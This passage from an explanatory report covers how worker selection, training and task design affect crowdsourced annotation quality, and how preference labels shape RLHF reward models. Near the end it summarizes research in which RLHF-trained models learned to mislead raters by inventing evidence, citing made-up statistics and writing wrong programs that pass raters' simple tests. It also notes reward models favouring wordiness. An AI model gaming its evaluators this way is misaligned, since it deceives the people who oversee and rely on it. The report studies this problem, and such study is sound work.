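5. Have a third worker merge the two sets, correct the answers and remove duplicates.

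Training each worker took about two hours of the worker's paid time and half an hour of a trainer's time. For 30 trainees, that is about 75 hours in total, or almost seven hours for each worker kept.

| | Untrained workers | Selected and trained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Roles found per verb | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Cost per verb | about 51 cents | 54.2 cents |

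The new labels cost about 19 cents per role, compared with 22, although these figures appear to leave out the cost of training.

Roit and colleagues pooled both groups' answers to build an answer key for 100 verbs. Three of the researchers then selected, corrected and added answers without knowing which group each had come from. They may have overlooked roles that both groups missed, so true recall is probably somewhat lower than reported.

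The researchers describe their workers' labels as on par with expert annotation. The closest they came to an independent test was a comparison with PropBank, an established collection annotated under a traditional scheme. On a sample of 200 sentences, the workers found 93.0% of PropBank's roles. The researchers also examined 100 of the workers' answers that were not in PropBank and judged 32 wrong or incomplete. Most of the others were roles that the sentence implies but PropBank leaves out by design.

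The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from training, because the new procedure also added a second question writer. If two untrained workers each find 70% of the roles and miss roles independently, together they will find 91%. In practice, both would tend to miss the same difficult roles, so the gain would be smaller. A later project, *QA-Align* (2021), used the same procedure to select and train workers but had only one of them label each verb. Its labels, checked against an expert's, matched the quality that Roit and colleagues had reported. Selection and training therefore probably account for a good part of the improvement.

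### Selection compared with training

In *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*, Scholman, Pyatkin and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of selecting workers from that of training them. Their workers labelled how one sentence relates to the next, for example as its cause, a contrast or an added detail. Because the formal scheme has 36 types of relation, workers labelled them indirectly. Some typed a linking word such as "consequently" between the sentences, while others wrote a question about one sentence that the other answers, such as "What is the result of…?" The researchers then converted these responses into formal labels.

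Untrained workers started immediately. Selected workers first did a recruitment task that corrected their mistakes as they worked. They also needed to have attended university and to want more work of this kind. Trained workers did a recruitment task and then two practice sessions of 20 items each, with immediate feedback. The table shows how well each group's majority label agreed with experts' labels on a text about influenza.

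| Kappa with experts | Linking word | Question | Earlier pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.18 | none |
| Selected | 0.41 | 0.28 | £1.88 |
| Selected, weakest workers removed | 0.58 | 0.45 | £1.88 |
| Selected and trained | 0.61 | 0.47 | £11.98 |

Two experts had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. Measured against that figure, selection and training together closed the gap between untrained workers and experts by about two thirds with linking words and about half with questions. This estimate is rough because the experts' kappa covers all the texts in the study and compares individuals, not a group's majority label.

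Scholman and colleagues conclude that selection alone can produce labels comparable in quality to those from training. However, the third row of the table excludes six workers because they agreed poorly with the experts on this same text, so a new project should expect a worse result. With those workers included, selection achieved only about 40% of the improvement with linking words and a third with questions.

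But a different comparison suggests that training had only a modest effect. Some workers annotated two other texts as their recruitment task, while others annotated the same texts as their final task, after training. With linking words, kappa after training was 0.06 lower for one text and 0.03 higher for the other. With questions, it was 0.09 and 0.13 higher. Training may therefore help more when the form is harder to use.

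Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from ambiguous text. The first practice session used sentence pairs that the researchers had written to have a clear relation. The majority label was right for all of these pairs with linking words and for 85% with questions.

Training was slow and expensive, mainly because people left. Of the 88 people who did a recruitment task for the training study, 46 dropped out, the researchers excluded 23 for poor work, and 19 completed everything. They estimate that a pool of ten trained workers costs about £160, compared with £36 for ten selected ones. Getting a first set of labels took about 205 hours with training and roughly 2% of that time with selection alone.

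### How the question shapes the answer

Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, then used both forms on 1,200 sentence pairs in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*. They recruited workers with a task that gave immediate feedback and required 50% accuracy, which is stricter than it sounds because there were 29 possible labels. Ten workers then labelled each pair with linking words, and ten others labelled it with questions.

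Pyatkin and colleagues counted every label that at least two workers had given to a pair. The two forms shared at least one label for 88% of pairs but produced identical sets for only 6%. Some of the differences came from the forms themselves.

Workers who typed "however", for example, then had to choose a more specific phrase, because "however" can signal several relations. The choices included "on the contrary", which indicates a contrast, and "despite this", which indicates that one thing happened in spite of another. "Despite this" fits grammatically into most sentences, so workers chose it often, including for some pairs the experts had labelled as contrasts.

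The question form caused other mistakes. In one pair, a man leaves his house, then gets into his car and drives off. Most workers wrote "After what he left the house?", probably meaning "What did he do after he left the house?" Their wording reversed the order of events in the label. The form also let workers copy only part of a sentence into their question. Many asked for details about a single phrase, which produced too many "detail" labels.

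Workers share these errors, so collecting more votes cannot correct them. The errors come from the researcher's design rather than the workers' background, and they carry over into trained models. Pyatkin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on linking-word labels lost more accuracy when tested on question-based labels than when tested on a new kind of text.

Using both forms can bring crowdworkers' labels closer to experts'. The linking-word form produced too many "result" labels, so the researchers simulated relabelling those pairs with the question form. In the simulation, the share of pairs with at least one label matching the experts' rose from 85.3% to 91.3% on Wikipedia text and from 56.9% to 59.6% on newspaper text. The researchers chose this fix after seeing the errors in the same data, so it might help less on new text.

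### Reputation filters and qualification tests

The simplest way to select workers is by their record on the platform, but there is little evidence that this helps. Adam, in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, summarizes a 2015 experiment by Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert in which workers counted people in pictures, rated the sentiment of tweets and picked the odd word out of a list. On all three tasks, workers who met a common standard (100 completed tasks and 95% approval) did worse than workers who did not have to meet it. In the glaucoma study, choosing workers with good records made no significant difference, and the poor results in *SummEval* came from workers with good records.

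These filters also make newcomers complete many poorly paid tasks before they qualify for better ones. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compares workers' qualifications with the quality of their work on two language tasks and concludes that researchers can require less of this work and still collect good data.

Testing workers on the task itself is more informative. In the experiment that Adam summarizes, a reading comprehension test improved the quality of workers' answers. But workers selected by a test can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries. They explained six qualities to 200 experienced workers, with examples, and tested them on three summaries. Only 26 passed, with at most one mistake, and 62 failed a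 simple check of whether they were reading the instructions. The 26 could then do an hour of further rating, and 12 completed it.

Eight of these 12 finished the main task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appears in another. Their agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. But on 50 sampled questions, their scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4's.

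Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the workers' accuracy because the margin of error on the 0.03 figure runs from −0.61 to 0.65. But the usual formula gives that range for ten questions, not 50. For 50 independent questions, it gives about −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out close agreement with the experts. The qualification test may also have measured the wrong skill, since it required yes-or-no judgments of qualities such as grammar and coherence.

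Selecting the 12 workers cost $514 in total, or about $43 each. The qualification task paid $1, which the researchers calculate as $2 an hour, and 174 people completed it but did not qualify for further work.

Hidden test questions, which several of the earlier projects used, can catch workers who become careless. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, found that workers who started out accurate usually stayed accurate, so they gave these workers hidden questions less and less often. Scholman and colleagues, however, found that the workers they had already selected agreed with the experts on from 16% to 78% of items in the influenza text, and recommend continued checks.

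### Practice, feedback and written rules

Hidden questions were one part of Liu and colleagues' method, which they call gated instruction. Their workers read sentences about people and places and marked whether each one stated where a person was born, had lived or had died, or the person's nationality. They had to ignore plausible guesses, such as that someone who works in a city also lives there.

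Workers first did a tutorial that explained every mistake, which they had to correct before continuing. They then answered five screening questions, also with feedback, and had to leave if they got most of them wrong. After that, they had to keep at least 80% accuracy on their last ten hidden questions.

An earlier project had labeled the same sentences using hidden test questions and a majority vote of five workers, but no tutorial. On a sample of 200 sentences, gated instruction, which combined a tutorial with tighter screening, raised precision from 0.50 to 0.77, recall from 0.70 to 0.78 and F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. This suggests that adding the tutorial and tighter screening made the labels much more accurate. However, the comparison may favor gated instruction, because two of the researchers made the answer key using the tutorial's rules, which the earlier workers had not necessarily learned.

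Better labels also improved software trained on them, though by less. A program trained on a large set of automatically labelled sentences had an F1 of 0.40. Adding 10,000 of the earlier crowd's labels raised it to 0.43, and adding gated-instruction labels for the same sentences raised it to 0.47.

Written rules seem less effective than practice. In *Better Crowdcoding*, Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) randomly assigned people to read a codebook, practise, do both or do neither before judging whether 30 online posts were uncivil. The trained coders who produced the answer key had used the same 572-word codebook. People who practised labelled seven posts and read an explanation of the correct label after each one.

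Budak and colleagues found that practice improved accuracy but a codebook did not. The evidence comes from the larger of their two experiments, on Mechanical Turk, because the differences were not significant among the 217 students in the first. Majority voting also improved accuracy significantly.

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among workers, but the experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not necessarily contradict this. The clearer instructions in Nakamura and colleagues' study did not significantly improve workers' agreement with the human standard. Perhaps written rules alone mainly make workers more consistent, and workers need practice with feedback to apply the rules as an expert would.

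Who gives the feedback also matters. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write reading comprehension questions that people could answer but that would be difficult for software. They randomly assigned workers to one of four procedures. In two of them, workers took a tutorial and then received feedback over several rounds, with only the better workers continuing after each round. Experts judged the questions in one of these two procedures, and other crowdworkers judged them in the other. The table shows how much more accurate people were than two language models on questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed.

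| | Lead over RoBERTa (points) | Lead over UnifiedQA (points) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Writers explain their questions | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Feedback and selection by crowdworkers | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Feedback and selection by experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback worked best. It cost $4.23 with the experts' time included, which was still less than crowd feedback. The experts also judged questions more consistently than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.65 compared with 0.33. Asking writers to explain their questions did not help, and about 48% of the sampled explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

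Only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expert feedback from that of selection. It also measured how difficult the questions were for software, and training a model on the more difficult questions did not noticeably improve the model. Still, the results suggest that crowdworkers teaching one another cannot easily replace experts. The experts spent an average of 30 minutes evaluating each worker, so their feedback is hard to provide on a large scale.

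### Pay and splitting the task

Higher pay improves accuracy less than screening or training. In Mitra and colleagues' experiment, some workers could double their pay by matching the majority's answer. This incentive had the least effect of all the methods tested, and it did not significantly improve accuracy when combined with screening or training. In the first QA-SRL project, workers received extra pay per question but still left almost a third of the roles unmarked. Extra pay may not help because workers may not know that an answer is incomplete.

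The timing of pay can affect which crowdworkers stay. Scholman and colleagues at first paid a £2 bonus at the end of training, and many workers took it and left. They then moved the bonus to the end of the labelling.

Splitting a task into steps can make it easier and lets someone correct the first answers. In Roit and colleagues' study, two trained workers who labelled the same verbs independently agreed at an F1 of 79.8%. After a third worker merged each pair's answers, labels from two separate teams agreed at 84.1%. But each extra step raises the cost of every item, whereas a worker needs training only once. In Mitra and colleagues' fourth task, judging the credibility of tweets, preparing workers in advance did slightly better than having them improve one another's answers, though the difference was not significant.

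### How often researchers report these methods

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. They judged the quality management good or excellent in most cases and subpar in 30%. The papers rarely mentioned training annotators, running a pilot study or labelling in rounds with corrections in between. Some researchers probably did these things without reporting them, so readers cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the crowd's ability or a lack of preparation. Klie and colleagues add that few studies have measured exactly how much such methods improve quality.

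### Objections to selecting and teaching workers

A screening test based on experts' answers can remove workers who disagree with the experts for good reasons. Suppose that 60% of workers interpret one kind of borderline post as the experts do, while the other 40% have a different but defensible interpretation. The test has seven clear questions and three borderline ones, and the pass mark is eight. The first group scores ten and passes, while the second scores seven and fails. Before the test, two randomly chosen workers would agree on a borderline post 52% of the time. Afterwards, any two of the remaining workers always agree, although nobody has learned anything and the posts are no clearer.

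Researchers can reduce this problem by testing workers only on questions with undisputed answers, as Liu and colleagues did. In the example, all the workers would pass, and their disagreement would remain visible in the labels. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the researchers want workers to apply a rule or give their own views.

Instructions can also narrow what workers produce. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written most of the questions. The most common wording pattern in each dataset's instructions appeared, on average, in 73% of the examples and in about 60% of what the workers wrote. For one dataset about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers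 any examples, the patterns became much less common.

This affects how well models appear to perform. Smaller models trained on the full datasets scored about 7% lower on questions that did not follow the pattern, and larger ones about 3% lower. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large and varied pool of examples. Showing workers more examples may not help, since they exaggerated the pattern in five datasets that had relatively many.

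Workers who choose from a list cannot copy wording in this way, but instructions can still influence them. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that describing some objects in more detail than others can make those objects seem more important. It also advises against telling annotators what result the researchers expect.

Another objection is that selected and trained workers are no longer typical lay people. Pyatkin and colleagues accepted only people with at least an undergraduate degree, and their workers, like Roit and colleagues', had practiced with feedback. The ultrasound game's accuracy filter similarly favored players with medical experience. This hardly matters to someone who only needs labels, but a study like Zhang and colleagues', in which 6% of applicants made it through, does not show how well an ordinary crowd would do.

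Individual biases are also less likely to cancel out in a small pool. Eleven workers produced Roit and colleagues' whole dataset, so one person's habits could affect a large share of it. Nangia and colleagues deliberately admitted enough workers to avoid this.

The skills in these experiments were fairly quick to teach. A careful reader can learn in a couple of hours to look for the reason behind an action, or to stop guessing where someone lives. None of the experiments tried to teach workers a profession such as medicine or law.

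## Choosing between AI answers

Deciding which of two chatbot answers is better can take professional knowledge that a short tutorial cannot teach, for example when the question is about a drug or a contract. Researchers call such a decision a preference label. AI companies train chatbots on these labels, so raters' mistakes can affect the answers users later receive.

### How preferences steer training

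The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

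The reward model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The training penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model assigned 88% to that choice, but 2.13 if it assigned 88% to the other answer, and the larger penalty changes the model's scores much more.

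For InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 prompts in the third step. People do not rate the answers in that step, so the reward model has to apply what it learned from raters to new answers. The labels also show only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

Companies have differed in how carefully they select raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers decided in 2022 not to filter workers by how well they agreed, although they removed a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, which can happen only if the raters' mistakes mostly cancel out.

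### Crowdworkers and experts judge the same pairs

MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale that included ties, so the two groups can be compared directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field and that there were 227 annotators in total.

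Jha (2026) compared the crowdworker and expert pools in *Whose Gold?*. With only two people in each pool, a majority vote often ends in a tie, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs). In the remaining disagreements, one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie.

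Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Many of these disagreements probably involve ties, which make up about a quarter of all labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses a stricter count, which leaves out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, and still finds disagreement about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref's pairs.

Two pairs of people from the same pool would also contradict each other sometimes, so the gap between the pools doesn't prove that expertise changed the labels. If all four annotators picked the better answer 80% of the time and made independent errors, then when both pairs were unanimous, they would choose different answers 11% of the time, which is more than Jha found.

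Jha's second dataset was MT-Bench, in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of the 246 unanimous cases and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. These two groups of experts therefore differed about as much as MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts did.

MultiPref provides some evidence that experts and crowdworkers favored slightly different models. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The models averaged about 3,500 comparisons each, so chance alone would typically produce shifts of about one point. MultiPref has no independent answer key, so it cannot show which group's choices were better.

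### Why the ranking did not change

Both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Rankings are more stable than single labels because a win rate averages thousands of comparisons, much as a party's position averages hundreds of sentences. If switching pools reversed 300 of a model's 3,500 comparisons, with half the reversals helping the model and half hurting it, its win rate would stay the same. For its win rate to rise by two percentage points, 185 of the reversals would have to help it and 115 hurt it.

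The result also depends on how far apart the models are. Neighboring models in Jha's ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points apart, and switching pools typically changed the difference between two models by 2.6 points. Jha calculates that the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping places, so they kept their order partly by luck.

If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighboring models would be 2.2 points apart. Each neighboring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be 86%. With twenty models, that chance would be over 99.9%.

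These are rough estimates. Jha supports the method by showing that it gives a 28% chance of a ranking change for six evenly spaced models, which matches the result of repeatedly resampling the real data. But the real models were not evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the method gives about 60%, so the match is partly a coincidence. A ranking change may also be minor. If two neighbors among ten models swap places, 44 of the 45 pairs keep their order.

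Jha warns that anything that uses labels one at a time is less safe than a ranking. Jha suggests that this includes training a reward model, but did not test it. But a reward model also learns from thousands of labels, so some errors should cancel out there too, depending on the kind of error.

### Language model judges and the crowd

Jha did test language model judges. Three models chose between the answers in 2,500 of the pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

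| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (%) | 46.9 | 42.7 | 43.2 |
| Agreement with crowdworkers (%) | 53.8 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Crowd's lead (points) | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Crowd's lead when inconsistent answers are included (points) | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Preference reversed when the order changed (%) | 44.6 | 24.5 | 23.7 |

The first three rows cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, but the difference shrinks when the other pairs are included, and for two judges it is then no larger than the margin of error. The choice between crowd and experts also mattered less than the technical set-up. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, the judge made the same choice as before on just 47.2% of pairs.

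In *SummEval*, by contrast, the largest judge agreed with the experts but not with the workers. Those two groups hardly agreed with each other. In MultiPref, however, the two pools agreed on most of the clear cases, so a judge that agrees with one pool will usually agree with the other.

Jha suggests that the judges may lean towards the crowd because their training used crowdworkers' preferences, but could not check this without access to the training data. The experts may also have relied on knowledge that the judges lacked, or have been less consistent than the crowd.

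### Random errors and shared errors

Define the strength of a preference as the share of people who choose the better answer minus the share who choose the other. If 80% choose the better answer, the strength is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Now suppose that a random fraction e of the labels get flipped, for example because raters click the wrong button. The expected strength becomes

observed preference = (1 − 2e) × true preference

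With e = 0.2, the better answer receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. The strength falls to 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is 0.6 times its original value. The better answer still receives most of the labels as long as fewer than half of them are flipped.

More labels can make up for this loss. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so when a fraction e of labels are flipped, it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to keep that variation equally small relative to the weakened preference. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% are flipped, 2.8 times when 20% are, and 25 times when 40% are.

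Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model trained directly on preferences, without a reward model. They show that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

1/(1 − 2e) × √(number of parameters / number of labels)

Their method corrects the training penalty for each pair:

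corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label as given − e × penalty for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the penalty that the unflipped label would have given. The researcher has to know e, or find a good value by trial. The proof also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped.

Shared errors break that assumption. Suppose raters always choose correctly on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, a hesitant correct answer appears beside a confident wrong one, and 70% of raters choose the wrong one, so 14% of all labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were random, collecting about twice as many labels would make up for them. But on the misleading pairs, the reward model learns to score the confident wrong answer about 0.85 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 70% preference. Collecting more labels from the same kind of rater only makes the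 estimate of that gap more precise. As in the earlier voting examples, taking a majority vote would increase the share of wrong labels.

The third training step then rewards the language model for answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. Such answers may become much more common than they were in the pairs that people rated.

Errors in real preference data don't appear to be purely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset are unreliable, and argues that unclear prompts cause more of the errors. Some of these labels may belong to pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets lean in particular directions. When they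 removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

A reward model can also develop a bias that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as wordiness had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. The study links the models' bias to patterns in their training data.

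### What experts look for in long answers

If crowdworkers and experts value different things in an answer, replacing one group with the other could change what a reward model learns. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) used Upwork to hire 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and explained their choices. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, or $6.50 to $13 an hour.

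The researchers then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 by crowdworkers who had rated answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that consulted web pages. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. The experts based their choice on completeness in 12 explanations and the crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers were more likely to base their choice on brevity or specific details. Both groups most often chose based on how easy an answer was to understand.

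One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to one that described a single theory, and noted that neither answer mentioned genetics. A lay reader could see that one answer gave more causes, but might not notice that genetics was missing.

The comparison is limited because the two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention everything. The crowdworkers could also choose whether to explain their decisions. The study therefore shows what people wrote about, but not how often each group picked the more accurate answer.

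Experts can also share habits, such as preferring longer answers. Choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts' preferences 68% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for the WebGPT crowdworkers' preferences. Longer answers may have been more complete, but a reward model trained on the experts' choices could still learn to score answers higher just for being longer. The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another, with kappa ranging from 0.40 to 0.65 in the four fields that had more than one expert.

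Medical answers give more direct evidence of what lay raters can miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The lay people rated all the chatbots favorably and similarly. For ChatGPT, they tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The groups were small, but lay ratings like these would do little to help a reward model tell sound medical answers from poor ones.

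Lay people may also share mistaken expectations. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) interviewed people in urban India. Several felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and one said antibiotics are "required" for fever because their own doctor always gives them. If many raters think this way, a reward model trained on their choices will give higher scores to answers that recommend unnecessary drugs.

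### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training a model to please imperfect raters. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

Both tasks had reliable answer keys. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the passage questions, and an average of 34 automatic tests checked each program. For the passages, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programs, they hired 10 students with programming experience. Raters had three minutes for each passage question and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

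For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments, and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

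| Before and after training (%) | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' judgments that were wrong | 42.9 to 58.5 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 31.3 to 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0 to 65.1 | 46.7 to 70.2 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

After the AI was trained, raters approved 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the AI was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were then wrong more than half the time.

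The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. One cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater accepted the answer because of them. Their programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' tests even when they were wrong. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote.

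Wen and colleagues also trained models to match the answer key. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than the training method itself.

The experiment did not compare lay people with experts. The raters had relevant skills but little time, and Wen and colleagues say that stronger or weaker raters might give different results. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each. Still, the results suggest that hiring specialists may not help much if they have to compare answers quickly. Even the reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit led to more convincing wrong answers.

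A more direct test would be to train two identical models, one on crowdworkers' preferences and one on experts', then have other experts check the answers without knowing which model wrote them. MultiPref has separate labels from the two groups, but Jha used them only to compare rankings and judges.

### Criteria written by physicians

For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians write down what a good answer should contain instead of only choosing the better of two. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and that a grader decides whether the answer meets it. For example, a criterion might give points for telling a patient to seek emergency care. A language model can then apply the criteria to new answers, so physicians don't have to read every one.

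Applying a criterion still takes judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians decided whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36.

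A few unusually strict or lenient physicians cannot explain this, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their decisions. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 82% came from the individual case, including how each physician reacted to it.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question left out information or was unclear. True medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

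OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. As with the political texts, this doesn't show that the model is as good as a panel of experts.

Experts' written criteria may also leave out part of what guides their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine technology experts had given to business proposals. They first adjusted the model using a description of each expert's background, then added the expert's own account of the criteria they had used. Adding this account made the model more accurate for one expert, less accurate for seven and no different for the other.

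The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have misremembered their reasons. Judging a proposal's likely market is also more subjective than checking whether an answer mentions emergency care. The result is a reason not to assume that a list of criteria can replace the expert who wrote it, but HealthBench's more specific criteria may work better.

### Hiring specialists to train AI

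AI companies now buy preference data from professionals, usually through specialist suppliers, as well as quick comparisons from anonymous workers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and last six weeks, with detailed instructions and weekly deliveries. Buyers often have to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. Work on mathematics or programming may have to be booked weeks in advance.

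News reports describe a similar change. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people doing this work include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees earning extra money and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

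Better models give companies a reason to hire more skilled annotators. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve them. Training such a model on crowdworkers' labels could make it worse, especially if the workers are misled by a confident tone that the model has learned to discount.

The amount of specialist labelling used to train current models is hard to establish. AI feedback has replaced much of the human feedback because it costs far less, and according to the textbook, the exact balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Companies also keep most of their preference data private, so outside researchers cannot check how much the specialists' labels improve the answers.
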